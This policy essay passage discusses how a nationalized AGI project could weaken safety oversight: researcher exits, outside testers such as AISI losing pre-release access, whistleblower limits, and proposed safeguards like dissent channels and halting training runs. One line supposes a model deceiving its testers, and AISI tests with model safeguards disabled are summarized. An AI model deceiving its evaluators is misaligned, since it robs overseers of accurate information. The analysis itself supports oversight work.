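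James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who resigned from the White House staff in 1966, described how staying in government to influence policy can fail. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he called the problem the "effectiveness trap". Officials who doubted the war kept quiet on each decision to preserve their influence over the next. George Ball, the under secretary of state, did object, and his colleagues made him their official devil's advocate. The war continued, while Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right and his colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side.

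Hirschman explains why leaving is especially hard when an organization could harm everyone. A customer who stops buying a bad car no longer suffers from its faults, but a researcher who leaves a dangerous AI project is still at risk. The worse the project gets, the more she may feel she has to stay to prevent a disaster.

A nationalized project would make both leaving and staying less effective. If the government had closed the private labs, a safety researcher who left could no longer study frontier models, and secrecy would keep her from fully explaining her resignation. If she stayed, her friends outside the project could not judge whether she still had any influence. Before joining, she could protect herself a little by writing down what would make her resign and showing it to someone she trusted.

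My reading of the evidence does not settle which choice is better.

 Much depends on whether the project's leaders listen, and on whether the researcher's other work there would speed up the race.

### Outside testers

The project could also lose the help of safety researchers it never employed. Academics, foreign government institutes and nonprofits such as METR study models that private labs release or share with them. If 100 safety researchers worked inside the labs and another 100 tested the same models from outside, a project that kept half the insiders and shut out all the outsiders would have 50 of the original 200.

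AISI's experience in 2026 shows how quickly outsiders can lose access to new models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

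Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

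On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister had privately lobbied for the change, according to Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

AISI was testing unreleased models again by December, when it published its next major results. OpenAI said the institute had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The model broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. AISI ran the test with the model's safeguards disabled and without human defenders, so it does not show what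 a criminal could do with the public version. But British officials learned enough from the test to tell organizations to reassess their risks.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to demand models and relies on the labs' goodwill. Under a nationalized project, it would depend on the American government's goodwill instead. Existing agreements might not help. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share models with AISI before deployment but counts only public release as deployment, so in May 2027 the British still don't know about the models it keeps for itself. They get limited access to one of these models that August, when the White House wants its closest allies' goodwill in case of a conflict. A secret project might never release its best models, so a promise like OpenBrain's might never apply to them.

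Academics could keep studying public models, but these models would fall further behind the project's own. Some dangers may appear only in more capable models, so academics' findings would become less useful to the project. The government could give some outside testers security clearances, but this would exclude most foreigners, and testers who needed the project's permission to publish would be less independent.

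### Reporting dangers from a classified project

Kokotajlo was able to tell a reporter how many safety researchers had left OpenAI. In a classified project, even the size of a safety team might be secret, and an employee who revealed it could lose her clearance or face prosecution. Outsiders might then never learn that the team had shrunk.

American law protects some people who report dangers through official channels. The Whistleblower Protection Act lets most federal employees take classified concerns to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing within an agency, but does not protect them if they make classified information public. Separate laws cover staff at intelligence agencies and their contractors, who can send an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general. The legal definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about public policy,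 and officials could argue that a dispute over how much risk to accept from a new model is a difference of that kind.

Employees of contractors outside the intelligence agencies can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this standard would cover many warnings about AI, because experts disagree so much about the risks and their timing. A researcher might have good reason to think a model was deceiving its testers but be unable to show what harm would follow, or when. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

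Retaliation would also be hard to challenge. The law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance as punishment for a protected report, but since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have mostly refused to review the merits of clearance decisions. Researchers would have to rely largely on inspectors general, who are themselves part of the executive branch. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

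### Proposed safeguards for staff

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, among other ways to give the project's researchers more say, a dissent channel modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A three-person panel from outside the employee's chain of command would examine a technical objection and have to resolve it. The employee could appeal, and could stay anonymous by having someone else present her case. This would be better than a petition that officials could ignore. But if only five people had access to the evidence, their managers would probably guess who had complained.

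She would also let any member of the technical staff immediately halt a training run that seemed dangerous, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would have the final say. She acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse this power, and suggests that staff could instead request a pause and get a quick review.

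The power to stop a training run is useful only if someone notices the danger. Suppose each safety researcher independently has a 1% chance of spotting a particular problem. With 100 researchers, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 50, it is about 39%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real researchers share information and blind spots. But a rule that lets everyone raise the alarm cannot make up for losing the people most likely to notice a problem.

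The board would include technical experts who understood catastrophic risks from AI, and Congress would give it power to approve or block major training runs. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from METR, Redwood Research and similar groups, partly because the project may have absorbed most of the labs' staff. The board could protect safety researchers' standing even if their numbers fell. The president could still weaken it by choosing members who agreed with him, although she suggests requiring Senate confirmation and limiting the number of members from one party.

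Her plan would need a lot of safety specialists. Besides the board, she wants an audit team, a separate team to estimate risks, and a research team for each approach to safety that the project pursues. If the project had only 50 safety researchers and put ten on each of the first two teams, 30 would be left for all the research. She proposes no measures to recruit or keep safety staff, so the plan could fail for lack of people even if the government adopted every rule in it.

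One of her proposals could help with this, although she makes it for another reason. She would set up a project at a national laboratory to develop ways to check whether countries obey limits on AI. It would sit outside the core AGI project and need less strict clearances, since the technology would be less sensitive, and it could work with foreign partners. It could therefore employ safety researchers who refused to help build AGI, and perhaps some whom the citizenship rule kept out of the core.
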